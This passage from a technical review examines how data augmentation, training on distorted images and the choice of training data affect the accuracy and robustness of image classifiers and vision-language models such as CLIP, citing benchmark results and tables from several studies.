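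*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) showed that part of the harm came from ImageNet's labels. Many images have several defensible labels, but only one counts as correct in ImageNet. For the 50 classes that suffered most, strong cropping reduced accuracy by 5% under the original labels but by 1% when every plausible label counted as correct. Under the new labels, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping.

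Some real errors remained. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Kirichenko and colleagues found that about 53% of the confusions in the worst-affected classes were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, and 16% were between practically identical classes. The other 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

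Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that had lost accuracy, but accuracy on those classes fell just as before. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the cropping has to change for the classes the network confuses them with. To help the network recognise "wheel", for example, the developer has to crop "car" images less tightly. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the crop for the 50 classes whose labels the network had begun to give wrongly to images of other classes. The table compares the accuracies in per cent.

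| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for all | 76.79 | 53.93 |
| Mild crops for all | 74.65 | 59.11 |
| No crops for harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 |
| Adjusted crops for over-predicted classes | 76.68 | 56.34 |

The adjustment gave the harmed classes a little under half the gain they would have got from mild cropping, and it lowered overall performance by 0.11 points. It relies on a fixed list of classes, which a model trained on captions doesn't have.

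### How CLIP responds to altered images

Tests on CLIP itself came later. In *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*, Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) tested three CLIP models and two versions of SigLIP, a similar model from Google. They altered captioned photographs from the Flickr8k dataset and added a description of the alteration to each caption, such as "this image has decreased sharpness". The alterations included rotations, flips, blur, noise and colour changes.

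In their first experiment, a model passed if the extended caption was more similar to the altered image than to the original. Guessing would score 50%, and the five models scored between 40.87% and 47.21%. One possible reason is that an alteration makes the objects harder to match with any caption, and this outweighs the effect of the added words.

The second experiment compared each altered image with two captions, one with the description and one without it. CLIP chose the extended caption at least 98.15% of the time, whereas the SigLIP models chose it 64.40% and 47.41% of the time. CLIP's high score is weak evidence of understanding, because the experiment didn't test whether CLIP would also have chosen the longer caption for unaltered images, as it might have. Anis and colleagues also note that the differences in similarity were very small.

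Finally, each model had to choose which of 27 descriptions matched the alteration. The best model was right 3.61% of the time, compared with 3.70% by chance. No model ranked the right description in its top five more than 18.40% of the time, compared with 18.5% by chance. Anis and colleagues suggest that invariance has left these models without an explicit understanding of alterations. Augmentation can hardly be the cause for CLIP, since OpenAI used only a random crop. A simpler explanation is that captions on the web seldom mention blur or rotation, so CLIP had few examples linking those words to their effects.

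CLIP's embeddings change when an image is altered. Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, applied nine alterations to 13,312 web images and measured how far each one moved an image's CLIP ViT-B/32 embedding. Noise moved it furthest by a wide margin. Horizontal flips, elastic distortion and changes of brightness and contrast moved it least. The paper gives conflicting accounts of perspective changes. The ranking partly reflects the strength chosen for each alteration. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.44 and 0.88 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which leaves little of the picture visible, while the blur covered only 3 to 7 pixels.

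How far an alteration moves an image's embedding is a poor guide to whether it preserves the label. A flip barely moves the embedding but reverses every answer about left and right, while moderate noise can move it further without changing any answer. Dahal and colleagues also compared images only with other images, so their measurements can't show whether a small shift is enough to change which caption scores highest.

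Newer models that answer in text do better with left and right. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) tested models from the Qwen-VL and InternVL3 families on 383 left-right questions and found accuracies from 72.1% to 93.2%. A fully equivariant model would reverse its answer whenever the image was mirrored, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer for the original and mirrored images on 46.0% of the questions, usually "left".

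The paper also mirrored the image encoder's position codes, the numbers that encode where each patch lies, without changing the pixels. This reversed 83.3% to 95.5% of the answers that had been consistent with the geometry. Mirroring the position codes in the language model reversed at most 2.5%. Information about left and right therefore seems to enter through the image encoder, which is also the part that training on flipped images with unchanged captions would affect.

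A model can handle an altered image without knowing what the alteration does. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read an image both before and after it was rotated 180 degrees, but could not predict the rotated version from the original.

### Keeping the image and the text in agreement

One remedy is to change the caption along with the image. Yi, Uzkent and colleagues (2023), in *Augment the Pairs*, applied this to phrase grounding, where a model draws a box around each object the caption mentions. Their software skips colour changes when the caption names a colour. Deleting the colour word instead would be a mistake, because "the red car" may pick out one car of several. When the software mirrors an image, it also rewrites any expressions in the caption that are on a list, such as "leftmost" and "upper left". Swapping every "left" for "right" would garble phrases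 like "the last slice left on the plate".

On large images, the method raised average precision, a score for the accuracy of the boxes, from 46.9 to 50.2 on expressions that single out one object. Many of these expressions mention sides. The gains on two other datasets were 0.5 and 1.0 points. The rewritten captions don't account for all of these gains, because the method also added blur and masking, but Yi and colleagues found that rewriting captions worked better than skipping the flip.

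Skipping the flip is simpler and may be enough when few texts mention sides. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for locating the edited part of an image from the editing instruction, originally flipped images and left the instructions unchanged. Since 5.728% of the instructions mentioned a side, flipping half the images made about 2.9% of the training examples inconsistent. Leaving images unflipped when their instructions mentioned a side improved agreement with human annotations on both datasets tested.

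Developers can also combine captions. MixGen blends two images and joins their captions. *Semantic Compositions Enhance Vision-Language Contrastive Learning* (2024) joined the central halves of two images and linked their captions with "and". This method's gains over ordinary CLIP training were larger on small training sets, which suggests that much of the benefit came from extra variety.

Another approach is to tell the model which alteration the software applied. UniCLIP describes it in 11 numbers: four for the crop, four for changes of colour and brightness, and one each for blur, flipping and greyscale. The image encoder $f_I$ never receives these numbers. They go only to the projection head $g_I$, the layers that turn the encoder's output into the final embedding:

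$$z = g_I\left(f_I(\mathcal{A}(x)),\, f_A(\mathcal{A})\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the alteration and $f_A$ turns its description into a vector. The head can learn to correct for the flip when the caption still says "on the right". If the encoder also received the description, it might learn to handle mirrored images only when they were labelled as mirrored, and a user's mirrored photograph has no such label. Lee and colleagues report that ignoring the mismatch lowered UniCLIP's performance and that correcting it helped. They tested classification and retrieval, so their results don't establish any gain against corruption or attack.

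*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes two designs. SLIP adds a loss that compares altered images with each other. This avoids matching them with captions that the alterations have made false, but still encourages the encoder to ignore the alterations. CLIP-rocket pairs altered images with altered captions and gives the strongly altered pairs their own projection head.

A developer who knows the task can leave out the harmful alterations. *RePercENT* (2026), which trains on images paired with figurative language, avoids changing hue and saturation because colour may convey the meaning, and its crops keep at least 95% of the image. But it also flips images horizontally and vertically, which would be a poor choice for captions about printed words or which side something is on.

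The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what users will ask. Xiao and colleagues' extended method, LooC++, postpones the choice of which alterations to ignore by keeping the separate embeddings and using a linear classifier to select among them for each task. On corrupted images, adding the rotation-sensitive embedding to the invariant one raised accuracy from 48.0% to 52.6%, while adding the texture-sensitive one lowered it to 44.1%. Training the classifier requires labelled examples, but zero-shot classification is meant to work without them.

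## Training on distorted images

Blur, noise and compression usually satisfy premise 1, because they leave the right answer to most questions unchanged. Training on them helps only as far as premise 2 holds, that is, if the distortions in use resemble those in training. Developers cannot train a model on every distortion that a lens, the weather or a file format might cause, so it matters whether training on some distortions also protects against others.

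Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so that the benchmark would measure robustness to unfamiliar distortions. Mintun and colleagues showed that this rule is too weak. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of alteration, and overlaid randomly altered copies of each image as AugMix does. None of the networks was trained on motion blur, but those trained with shifts and other geometric changes did much better on motion-blurred images than a network trained on clean ones. Those trained with colour changes did no better than the clean-image network. Overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something close to motion blur, so the first group had trained on similar images without breaking the rule.

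### Measuring how alike two distortions are

Comparing pixels can't reveal this kind of likeness, because two bursts of random noise differ at almost every pixel but spoil a picture in the same way. Mintun and colleagues instead compared how distortions affect a neural network. They took a classifier trained with only the usual augmentation and used the values in its last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Write $\hat{f}(x)$ for these values when the input is image $x$. An alteration $t$ then has the feature vector

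$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

which is the average shift that $t$ causes over a sample of images. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each picture and leaves the typical effect of the alteration. Two alterations are alike if their feature vectors lie close together.

A training scheme contains many alterations, so measuring its distance from a corruption also requires a rule. Comparing the scheme's average with the corruption's average predicts errors badly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered very bright or dark pixels) and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noise in the mixture, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained noise. The researchers suggest that networks can memorise rare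 examples, so a few close alterations are enough to keep the error low.

Their own measure, the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD), therefore uses only the closest alteration:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\|$$

Here $A$ is a set of alterations drawn from the training scheme $p_a$. The exact form of the corruption varies from image to image, and $p_c$ is the distribution over those forms.

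Suppose the hidden layer has only two values and impulse noise shifts them by (10, 0) on average. Of a scheme's 100 alterations, 99 are blurs that shift the values by (0, 10), and one is a different kind of noise that shifts them by (9, 0). The average shift is (0.09, 9.9), about 14 away from that of impulse noise. The closest single alteration is 1 away, so the MSD is 1, and the scheme should protect well against impulse noise.

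To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour, and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. They then compared each subset's MSD with the network's error on CIFAR-10 images under each of the 15 corruptions. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched exactly, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. They suspect that brightness varies too much between images for an average shift to capture it.

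The measure also showed some unexpected similarities. Patch Gaussian, which adds random noise inside a square patch, came close to glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels at random. Despite its name, glass blur behaves more like noise than blur for these networks.

A correlation across subsets doesn't prove that likeness causes the gain, because subsets with more alterations are more likely to contain a close one, and variety might help in some other way. In a second experiment, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, ranked them by their distance from the test corruptions, and trained networks on fixed selections from the list. Training on the closest ones gave about 1 point more accuracy than ordinary AugMix, and training on the most distant ones gave about 5 points less. Since all the alterations came from the same method, likeness is the most plausible explanation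 for the difference. About 100 of the closest alterations were enough to beat AugMix, which normally uses about 5 million different ones.

### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If the gains on ImageNet-C come from training distortions that resemble the test ones, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new distortions from common image filters and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including checkerboards, concentric waves, scattered sparkles and the ripples that light makes through water. They set the strengths so that a ResNet-50 trained with the usual augmentation made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one, and they fixed the procedure before looking at any other method's results.

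The table gives each method's error on each set in per cent, followed by its improvement over the baseline in percentage points. AutoAugment uses combinations of alterations that a search found best for clean accuracy. ANT learns noise that is especially hard for the classifier, and DeepAugment alters an image's representation inside another network.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, unlike set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, unlike set |
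|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix gained almost the same amount on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian only about 13%. AugMix combines many kinds of distortion, while Patch Gaussian uses one, so AugMix is more likely to include something close to an unfamiliar corruption. The last three rows are less comparable with the baseline because other research groups trained those models with different settings.

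Even the smaller gains came from a few of the ten distortions. All the methods did much better than the baseline on one called blue-noise sample, where AugMix cut the error from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues concede that it resembles impulse noise and that their measure may have wrongly placed it far away. Without this distortion and the checkerboard, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline. AugMix would still lead by about 3 points.

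To check whether the new corruptions are simply harder for any robust network, Mintun and colleagues tested five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the unlike set than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by at most 1.1 points. The drop therefore seems specific to networks whose robustness comes mainly from augmentation.

These networks were all image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. The size of the effect could well differ in CLIP, whose training photographs from the web already include some blur and compression. CLIP's vision transformers also lack batch normalisation, which accounts for part of the gain in the classifiers. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using averages stored during training. When Mintun and colleagues recomputed only those averages on altered images, without training the network on them, the errors still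 followed the MSD, though less closely. A vision transformer rescales each input separately, so it has no stored averages to correct.

### Training on mixed pairs and on snow

Some augmentation for vision-language models, such as MixGen, doesn't imitate a distortion. MixGen blends two images and joins their captions. Given a retriever captioned "a golden retriever on a lawn" and a bus captioned "a red bus at a stop", it overlays the images and uses both phrases as the caption. Unlike the blended labels in *mixup*, the joined caption has no weights, so it would describe the bus as fully as the dog even if the bus made up only 5% of the blend. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) describes MixGen as preserving the relationship between image and text, which is premise 1. MixGen may give a model more variety to learn from, but premise 2 offers little reason to expect protection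 against noise or compression, since a blended image resembles neither.

A more direct approach is to find the distortions that a model handles badly and train on those. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisMoDAI*, built an interactive tool for this and tried it on BLIP-2, a captioning model. A doctoral student who works on robust learning used the tool to examine BLIP-2's captions for photographs with artificial snow. The scores were worst at the fourth of five severity levels, where the error rate for relations between objects, such as what stands beside what, rose from 57.87% to 72.44%. The scores partly recovered at the fifth level.

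The tool groups images that look alike and produce similar errors. In the largest group, BLIP-2 often treated the artificial snow as part of the scene, and the tool labelled the group "snow fall from ceiling". In one bathroom photograph, BLIP-2 also mistook the bathtub for a sink. The student selected 132 images from this group for training.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned four copies of BLIP-2 on snowy images using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the copies on 1,000 other images with snow of the same severity. The table gives two scores that compare the model's captions with captions written by people. BLEU-1 measures how many of the model's words also occur in the human captions, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

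| Fine-tuning images, all with snow | CIDEr | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0419 | 0.6932 |
| 4,000 training images | 1.0797 | 0.7070 |
| 132 chosen at random | 1.0779 | 0.7072 |
| 132 with the highest error rate | 1.0754 | 0.7087 |
| 132 from the student's group | 1.0813 | 0.7098 |

The student's selection scored highest on both measures, but 132 images chosen at random produced 91% of its gain in CIDEr. The images with the highest error rate produced the smallest gain in CIDEr. The remaining differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them. A small number of snowy images did as well as 4,000, and choosing them from observed failures made little difference.

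Even the overall gain is hard to attribute to snow, because the comparison lacks a copy of BLIP-2 fine-tuned on the same images without snow. The training photographs and captions came from COCO, as did the test images, so some of the improvement may come from learning COCO's caption style. The test also used the same distortion as the training, so it doesn't show whether training on snow would help with rain or fog.

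### Where current models fail

Developers need to know a model's weaknesses before they can train on them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured these weaknesses in open-weight LVLMs with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It used 49 image alterations, 42 at three severities and seven that are either on or off, such as flipping or converting to greyscale, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison tested nine models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions from two datasets. MMBench has many questions about what is visible in a picture, and MMMU-Pro has harder questions on academic subjects.

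Most mild alterations barely reduced accuracy. At the lowest severity on MMBench, accuracy fell by at most 1 point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and alteration. A few alterations caused the large losses. The table shows the average loss in points for each family of alterations on MMBench at the highest severity.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
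| Enlargement | 28.65 | 30.56 | 32.12 | 33.47 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.32 | 26.30 | 23.45 | 24.74 |
| Zoom blur | 10.94 | 13.36 | 13.25 | 9.67 |
| Solarising | 9.03 | 12.93 | 10.08 | 8.50 |
| Pixelation | 6.06 | 12.97 | 11.37 | 8.26 |
| Shot noise | 5.12 | 12.39 | 12.90 | 5.62 |

Elastic distortion warps the image as if it were printed on rubber, and solarising inverts the brighter pixel values. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL models by 0.31 points and those of the InternVL3.5 models by 0.63.

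The loss in performance from enlargement is puzzling, because making an image six times as large does not in itself remove anything from it. Saxena and colleagues attribute the loss to artefacts from interpolation, the step that fills in the new pixels. They suggest that these artefacts and warping both disrupt a vision transformer's image patches, while changes in brightness or compression leave the patches' layout intact. This remains a hypothesis, because the benchmark contains no experiment that isolates the patches. If the software also cropped or shrank the enlarged image to fit the model, that step could explain some of the loss too.

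Flipping images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1, and mirroring them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues altered the images but kept the original questions and answers, so a model would lose marks for correctly reporting the new colour of a car or the new position of a dog. These three results therefore mix violations of premise 1 with real failures of robustness, and the benchmark doesn't separate them.

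Model size was a poor predictor of robustness. The 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy on 3.8% of the MMBench settings. Step-by-step reasoning did not prevent large losses. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL answered directly, no setting lowered either model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by more than 10 points, but 13.2% of settings did so for the versions trained to reason at length. However, the reasoning models had higher clean accuracy, so larger drops were possible.

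### Severity and the choice of questions

Saxena and colleagues describe visual severity as a weak predictor of harm. Their clearest example is glass blur, which lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points at its lowest setting, more than heavy compression or many other strong distortions. It did less harm at higher settings. The settings they list for glass blur change only the width of the blur. If the software shuffled the pixels equally at all three levels, the extra blur may have smoothed over some of the shuffling, and the "high" setting wouldn't be more severe in the way that affects the model.

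Within a single type of alteration, severity predicted harm fairly well on MMBench. The average rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71, and the loss did not rise consistently with severity in 30.2% of model-alteration pairs. On MMMU-Pro, the correlation was 0.34, and the loss did not rise consistently in 56.1% of pairs.

Chance probably explains part of the weaker result. Saxena and colleagues argue that their figures reflect true model behaviour because they fixed every random choice in the alterations, but they tested only 532 MMMU-Pro questions. At the lowest severity, alterations turned 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right. The net loss is about two questions, and a change of two or three questions can easily reverse the order of the severities.

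MMMU-Pro also depends less on the images. To measure this, Saxena and colleagues removed the images altogether and recorded how far accuracy fell. The average drop was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. They then expressed the harm from an alteration as a share of what the image had contributed:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{no image}}}$$

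Relative corruption error (RCE) is the accuracy a model loses when its images are altered, divided by the accuracy the images had added. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the original images and 42.0% without images, so the images added 48.2 points. The most damaging alteration lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, for an RCE of 30.2 / 48.2, or 63%. On MMMU-Pro, its largest loss was 9.0 points, but the images had added only 11.4, so the RCE was 79%.

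By this measure, MMMU-Pro was more fragile than MMBench, although it had seemed more robust. The average RCE at the highest severity was 13.0% on MMMU-Pro and 9.7% on MMBench. Strong zoom blur removed 77.6% of the images' contribution on MMMU-Pro, compared with 24.7% on MMBench. But the measure becomes unstable when the images contribute little. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from MMMU-Pro's images, and its average RCE was negative, which would suggest that distortion helped.

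Saxena and colleagues recommend adding strong resampling, elastic distortion, flips and blur to the training of vision-language models. They didn't train a model this way, so their benchmark shows where models fail but not whether this training would help. Flipped images would also need corrected captions.

### Practised, similar and unlike distortions

A single robustness score can hide differences between a model's gains on the distortion it was trained on, on similar distortions, and on dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-10, training with Patch Gaussian lowered the error on blue-noise sample, which looks much like the noise Patch Gaussian adds, from 42.9% to 9.0%. It raised the error on images with chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a cheap lens produces, from 42.9% to 59.5%. Premise 2 therefore matters for classifiers, since training on the wrong distortion can leave a network worse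 off than training on none.

Mintun and colleagues propose treating the set of distortion types as a small dataset. ImageNet-C has only 15 types, and many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic alterations, so researchers can easily fit their methods to the test unintentionally. They can avoid this by choosing between methods on one set of distortions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. ImageNet-C includes extra distortions for choosing between methods, but they are too similar to the main 15 to be suitable.

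For vision-language models, the BLIP-2 experiment measured only the first outcome. The failures in *VLM-RobustBench* would be a good starting point for measuring all three. A developer could fine-tune an LVLM on images with elastic distortion, then test it on the same distortion, other kinds of warping, and shot noise. Comparing it with a second copy, fine-tuned for equally long on the unaltered images, would show how much of any gain came from the distortion.

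## Natural distribution shift: altered images or more varied data

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy for drawings than for noise or compression, since no simple filter produces a drawing. The alternative is to train on images that already vary in the relevant ways. CLIP recognises drawings and paintings much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet do, although OpenAI altered its training images only by cropping them. Researchers have therefore investigated where this robustness comes from and whether altering images can add to it.

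### Effective robustness

A model's accuracy on a shifted test set depends partly on how accurate the model is in general. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tend to have higher accuracy on its shifted versions. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers take many baseline models and fit a function $\beta$ that gives the expected accuracy on the shifted set for any ImageNet accuracy. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is

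$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

For example, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which gives a rough baseline of $\beta(a) = a - 12$. In the RoZ benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured 76.20% on ImageNet and 64.30% on ImageNetV2 for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50x16 encoder scored 70.67% and 64.14%. The baseline predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 64.20% for the ResNet-101 and 58.67% for CLIP. Although the two models are almost equally accurate on ImageNetV2, their effective robustness is therefore 0.10 and 5.47 points, respectively.

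This measure can make a weak model look robust. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on both sets, so its accuracy doesn't drop. Wang and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted set produced by a method meant to improve it. A useful method should raise both measures.

### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues list five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier that could explain CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, learning from captions instead of class labels, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

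They rule out dataset size because earlier studies found that training on a random subset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

To test the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images and named the result ImageNet-Captions. The text mentions the image's class in 94% of cases. They then trained a small CLIP model on the images and captions, and the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the images and class labels.

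The caption model was much less accurate than a classifier trained on all the images, which scored 48.7% on ImageNet. A fair comparison therefore uses classifiers trained on fewer images. The table gives accuracies in per cent. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
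|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The caption model scores between the two classifiers on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. It does worse than both on sketches and better than both on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no consistent advantage when the images were the same. OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, by contrast, scores about as well on ImageNet-R as on ImageNet.

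Fang and colleagues tested whether 463,622 captions were too few for language to help by starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which was already trained on 400 million captions. Effective robustness did not improve, although accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder frozen.

Next they changed the training images to YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this set have some effective robustness. They started with a network trained on the images without captions, using SimCLR, a contrastive method like MoCo. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.69 million images that matched exactly one class. After fine-tuning on these labels, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and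 captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Replacing the text encoder with simple word matching therefore reduced accuracy and robustness only slightly.

Prompts had little effect on robustness either. In over a hundred experiments, Fang and colleagues varied the wording, the class names and the number of prompts per class, and surrounded class names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses would have had the same effect.

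To test the contrastive loss, they examined SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn from altered copies of images. All three had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. These methods rely heavily on cropping and colour changes, but those alterations did not make ImageNet photographs as useful for robustness as YFCC's more varied ones.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand. The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters, but they don't show which property of the images is responsible. YFCC and CLIP's training set can be described as more diverse, but the researchers didn't vary diversity while holding everything else constant.

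Other training choices may matter somewhat more than "almost all" suggests. In *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (Li, Xie and Cubuk, 2024), training CLIP models for 32 passes through the same 25 million image-text pairs, rather than 16, did not improve accuracy on ImageNet but clearly improved it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

### More sources can dilute robustness

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining several image collections works better than using any one of them, as it should if variety were all that mattered. They used six sources of captioned images: Flickr (YFCC), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT), the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, and two wider web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs from each source.

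No data source was best for every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were much better than the rest on ImageNet-R. The source made almost no difference on ImageNetV2, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. For a given ImageNet accuracy, these models' accuracy on the shifted sets fell between that of models trained on 15 million YFCC pairs and that of models trained on 15 million LAION pairs. Changing the proportions of the mixture moved the results smoothly between these two levels. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy as the smaller mixture. More data can still improve accuracy on drawings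 by making the model better in general, but adding the second source reduced the effective robustness that the better source provided.

This contrasts with the experiments on motion blur and impulse noise by Mintun and colleagues, where a small share of noisy images kept the error on noise low. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, since those networks learned ten classes over many passes through a small dataset. For CLIP, a few drawings among millions of photographs apparently do not work as well as a large share of drawings. A developer who expects a particular shift should therefore choose a source that covers it well, and adding unrelated sources may reduce the benefit.

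### The data-overlap objection

Overlap between training and test data could also explain CLIP's apparent robustness. Its training images and the images in the shifted test sets both came from the web, so the training data may include some of the test images or near copies of them.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so Wang and colleagues used YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr images that they describe as a subset of it. They compared embeddings from a CLIP image encoder and removed test images whose cosine similarity to a training image exceeded a threshold. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered textures are unlikely to occur on the web. A search with Google Images also found very similar or identical copies of some ImageNetV2 photographs. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap between training and test images may explain at least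 part of CLIP's robustness to natural shift.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. A test image that closely resembles many web images may be a typical, easy example, and removing it would lower any model's accuracy. Running an ImageNet-trained classifier on the same reduced test set would help separate the two explanations. Overlap is also unusually likely in ImageNetV2, because its makers followed ImageNet's collection process and much of ImageNet came from Flickr. CLIP's advantage is much larger on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNetV2.

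Removing images from the training set is a more direct test, because it shows what a model learns without them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), which predates the RoZ benchmark, removed every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images were. Models trained on the remaining data did not lose significant accuracy, and they were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. High similarity to the test images therefore can't fully explain CLIP's robustness, though it could still explain part of it, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

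The result also complicates premise 2. If robustness required training images that closely resembled the test images, removing the closest ones should have eliminated most of the robustness. The remaining data may still have included drawings of other objects or in other styles, and these may have taught the model to recognise objects in drawings generally. A measure of similarity between individual images would not detect this.

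### What cropping and colour changes add

Fang and colleagues present some of the clearest evidence on augmentation in the appendices to their paper. They normally trained their classifiers on crops that kept at least 90% of each image. They trained another classifier on the same images and labels, but with full random crops and horizontal flips.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how this changed effective robustness. The baseline is a straight line fitted to the classifiers trained with mild crops on 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the images. It gives the expected accuracy on each shifted set for a classifier that scores 54.3% on ImageNet. All values are in per cent except the last column, which is in percentage points.

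| Test set | Mild crops | Full crops and flips | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.7 | 54.3 | – | – |
| ImageNetV2 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 44.3 | +0.7 |
| ObjectNet | 15.8 | 18.7 | 18.1 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 21.6 | 20.8 | 24.2 | −3.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 10.8 | 10.7 | 12.6 | −1.9 |

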